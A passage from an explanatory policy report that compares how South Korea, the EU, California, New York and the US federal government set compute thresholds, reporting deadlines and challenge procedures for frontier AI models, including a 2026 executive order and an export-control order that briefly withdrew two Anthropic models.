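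The reporting deadlines are less settled than the compute threshold. According to Baker Botts, an earlier draft of the notice required developers to submit their results three months after "confirmation" and annually after that. The 2026 draft described by BSA would require a first report of a safety incident within 24 hours, a second within seven days of the first, and a final one within 15 days of the first. In August, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group had finished reviewing the Act. The group is considering whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them.

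The Act has a confirmation procedure in Article 33, but the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists it under "high-impact AI", a separate category based on sensitive uses such as healthcare and energy. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the same product can fall into both categories. A company contesting its status under Article 32 would probably have to argue with the ministry, and then challenge any order to correct a breach. Under general Korean law, going to court does not automatically suspend such an order.

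The South Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none should come before 22 January 2027. The duties apply in the meantime, as they did in the EU before August 2026. The maximum fine after that will be 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company that breaches Article 32 risks this fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the breach. For a large developer, harm to its reputation would be a stronger deterrent.

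The compute threshold is in the decree, so the Korean government can revise it without the National Assembly amending the Act. In principle, this makes it the easiest of the published thresholds to change.

### Federal action in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

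The framework is officially voluntary. Just Security notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and argues that the president could not have imposed it without new legislation or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power.

Outsiders cannot check which models the framework covers. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models. The EU and the two states do not exempt open models from their main safety duties.

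The government also acted against a model that was already on sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States. A company that does not know its users' nationalities may have no practical way to comply other than withdrawing the model for everyone.

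The apparent cause was a report from Amazon that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. It also suggests that hostility towards Anthropic may have played a part.

Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor says the company acted under pressure from the administration, and treats the limits on both companies' models as a shift towards licensing. The Center for American Progress calls the federal framework a de facto licensing system.

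The government influenced when these two companies could sell their models and to whom, so "licensing" fairly describes the effect on them. But a normal licensing system also has published criteria, an application and a decision the applicant can appeal. Two cases in one month do not establish that the government would treat every developer of a similar model the same way.

### Published thresholds compared with individual orders

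A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP can know months ahead that California's law will apply, and can budget for the work. Anthropic had no such way to predict the June order, because the trigger was apparently a flaw found after release. Customers also had no reason to expect that a product they relied on would be unavailable for 19 days. However, a developer who knows a threshold in advance can also avoid it by planning a model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

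When a new danger appears, issuing an individual order is much faster than changing a threshold. Regulators cannot tell from compute that a model's safeguards have failed, and the Commerce Department could act without waiting for a legislature. If California's Department of Technology recommends a new threshold in January 2027, lawmakers still have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect in January 2028. But a threshold can require a developer to assess risks before release, while the June order came only after people were using the model.

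Published thresholds and export-control orders differ most in how a company can challenge them. A company can dispute whether it meets a published threshold by arguing about facts such as its compute and revenue, which a court can check against a statute. To challenge an export-control order, it has to dispute the government's judgement about national security, to which American courts usually defer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review of agency action. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. It can usually appeal within the Commerce Department as well, but the order remains in force unless the department grants a stay.

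According to Just Security, courts would quickly stop a licensing system that had no basis in statute. But a company would have to sue first. OpenAI limited its release even though there was no published order to challenge, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic's models were back on sale before most lawsuits would have reached a judgment.

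The Commission's power to designate a model comes with published criteria, a chance to comment and full court review, which shows that a decision about a single model can have better safeguards. These would have slowed the Commerce Department, perhaps by months. An emergency power that expired after a few weeks unless the government published its reasons would keep most of the speed and give the company something definite to contest.

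### How the designs compare

| Regime | What triggers the duties | When they start | How a developer can object | How the trigger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | During training, on the Commission's reading; on notice of an Annex XIII designation | Rebuttal, reassessment or court, depending on how the model entered the tier | Delegated act |
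| California | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | From the start of training, with reports due by release | In court | New legislation, after yearly advice |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement on file | At a hearing on the disclosure duty, or in court | New legislation, after yearly advice from 2028 |
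| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, the most advanced technology and a serious, widespread risk | Once all three conditions are met; the duties span the lifecycle | With the ministry, then in court | Government decree |
| US federal government in 2026 | No published threshold | Before release if the developer cooperates, or whenever the government issues an order | Appeal within the department; limited court review | Government discretion |

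The EU's rules let the Commission impose duties on an efficient model below the threshold and exempt a weak one above it, but the procedure is complicated and sets the Commission no firm deadlines. In the Commission's view, a provider that contests the presumption must keep complying in the meantime.

California and New York give up that flexibility for a test that companies can apply themselves using two numbers. Their approach suits transparency duties, because wrongly covering a weak model costs its developer relatively little. It would be harder to defend if the states later required expensive evaluations or could block a release. The revenue test protects small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded developer with little revenue from most of the duties, however dangerous its model is.

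South Korea's law is the least likely to burden a harmless model, because its safety duties apply only when a developer meets all three conditions. As a result, the duties may apply to almost no developers, and they do not cover any model below 10^26 FLOP, even a dangerous one. The US federal government can act on such a model if it learns of the danger and has a suitable legal power, but developers cannot tell in advance what will prompt it to act.
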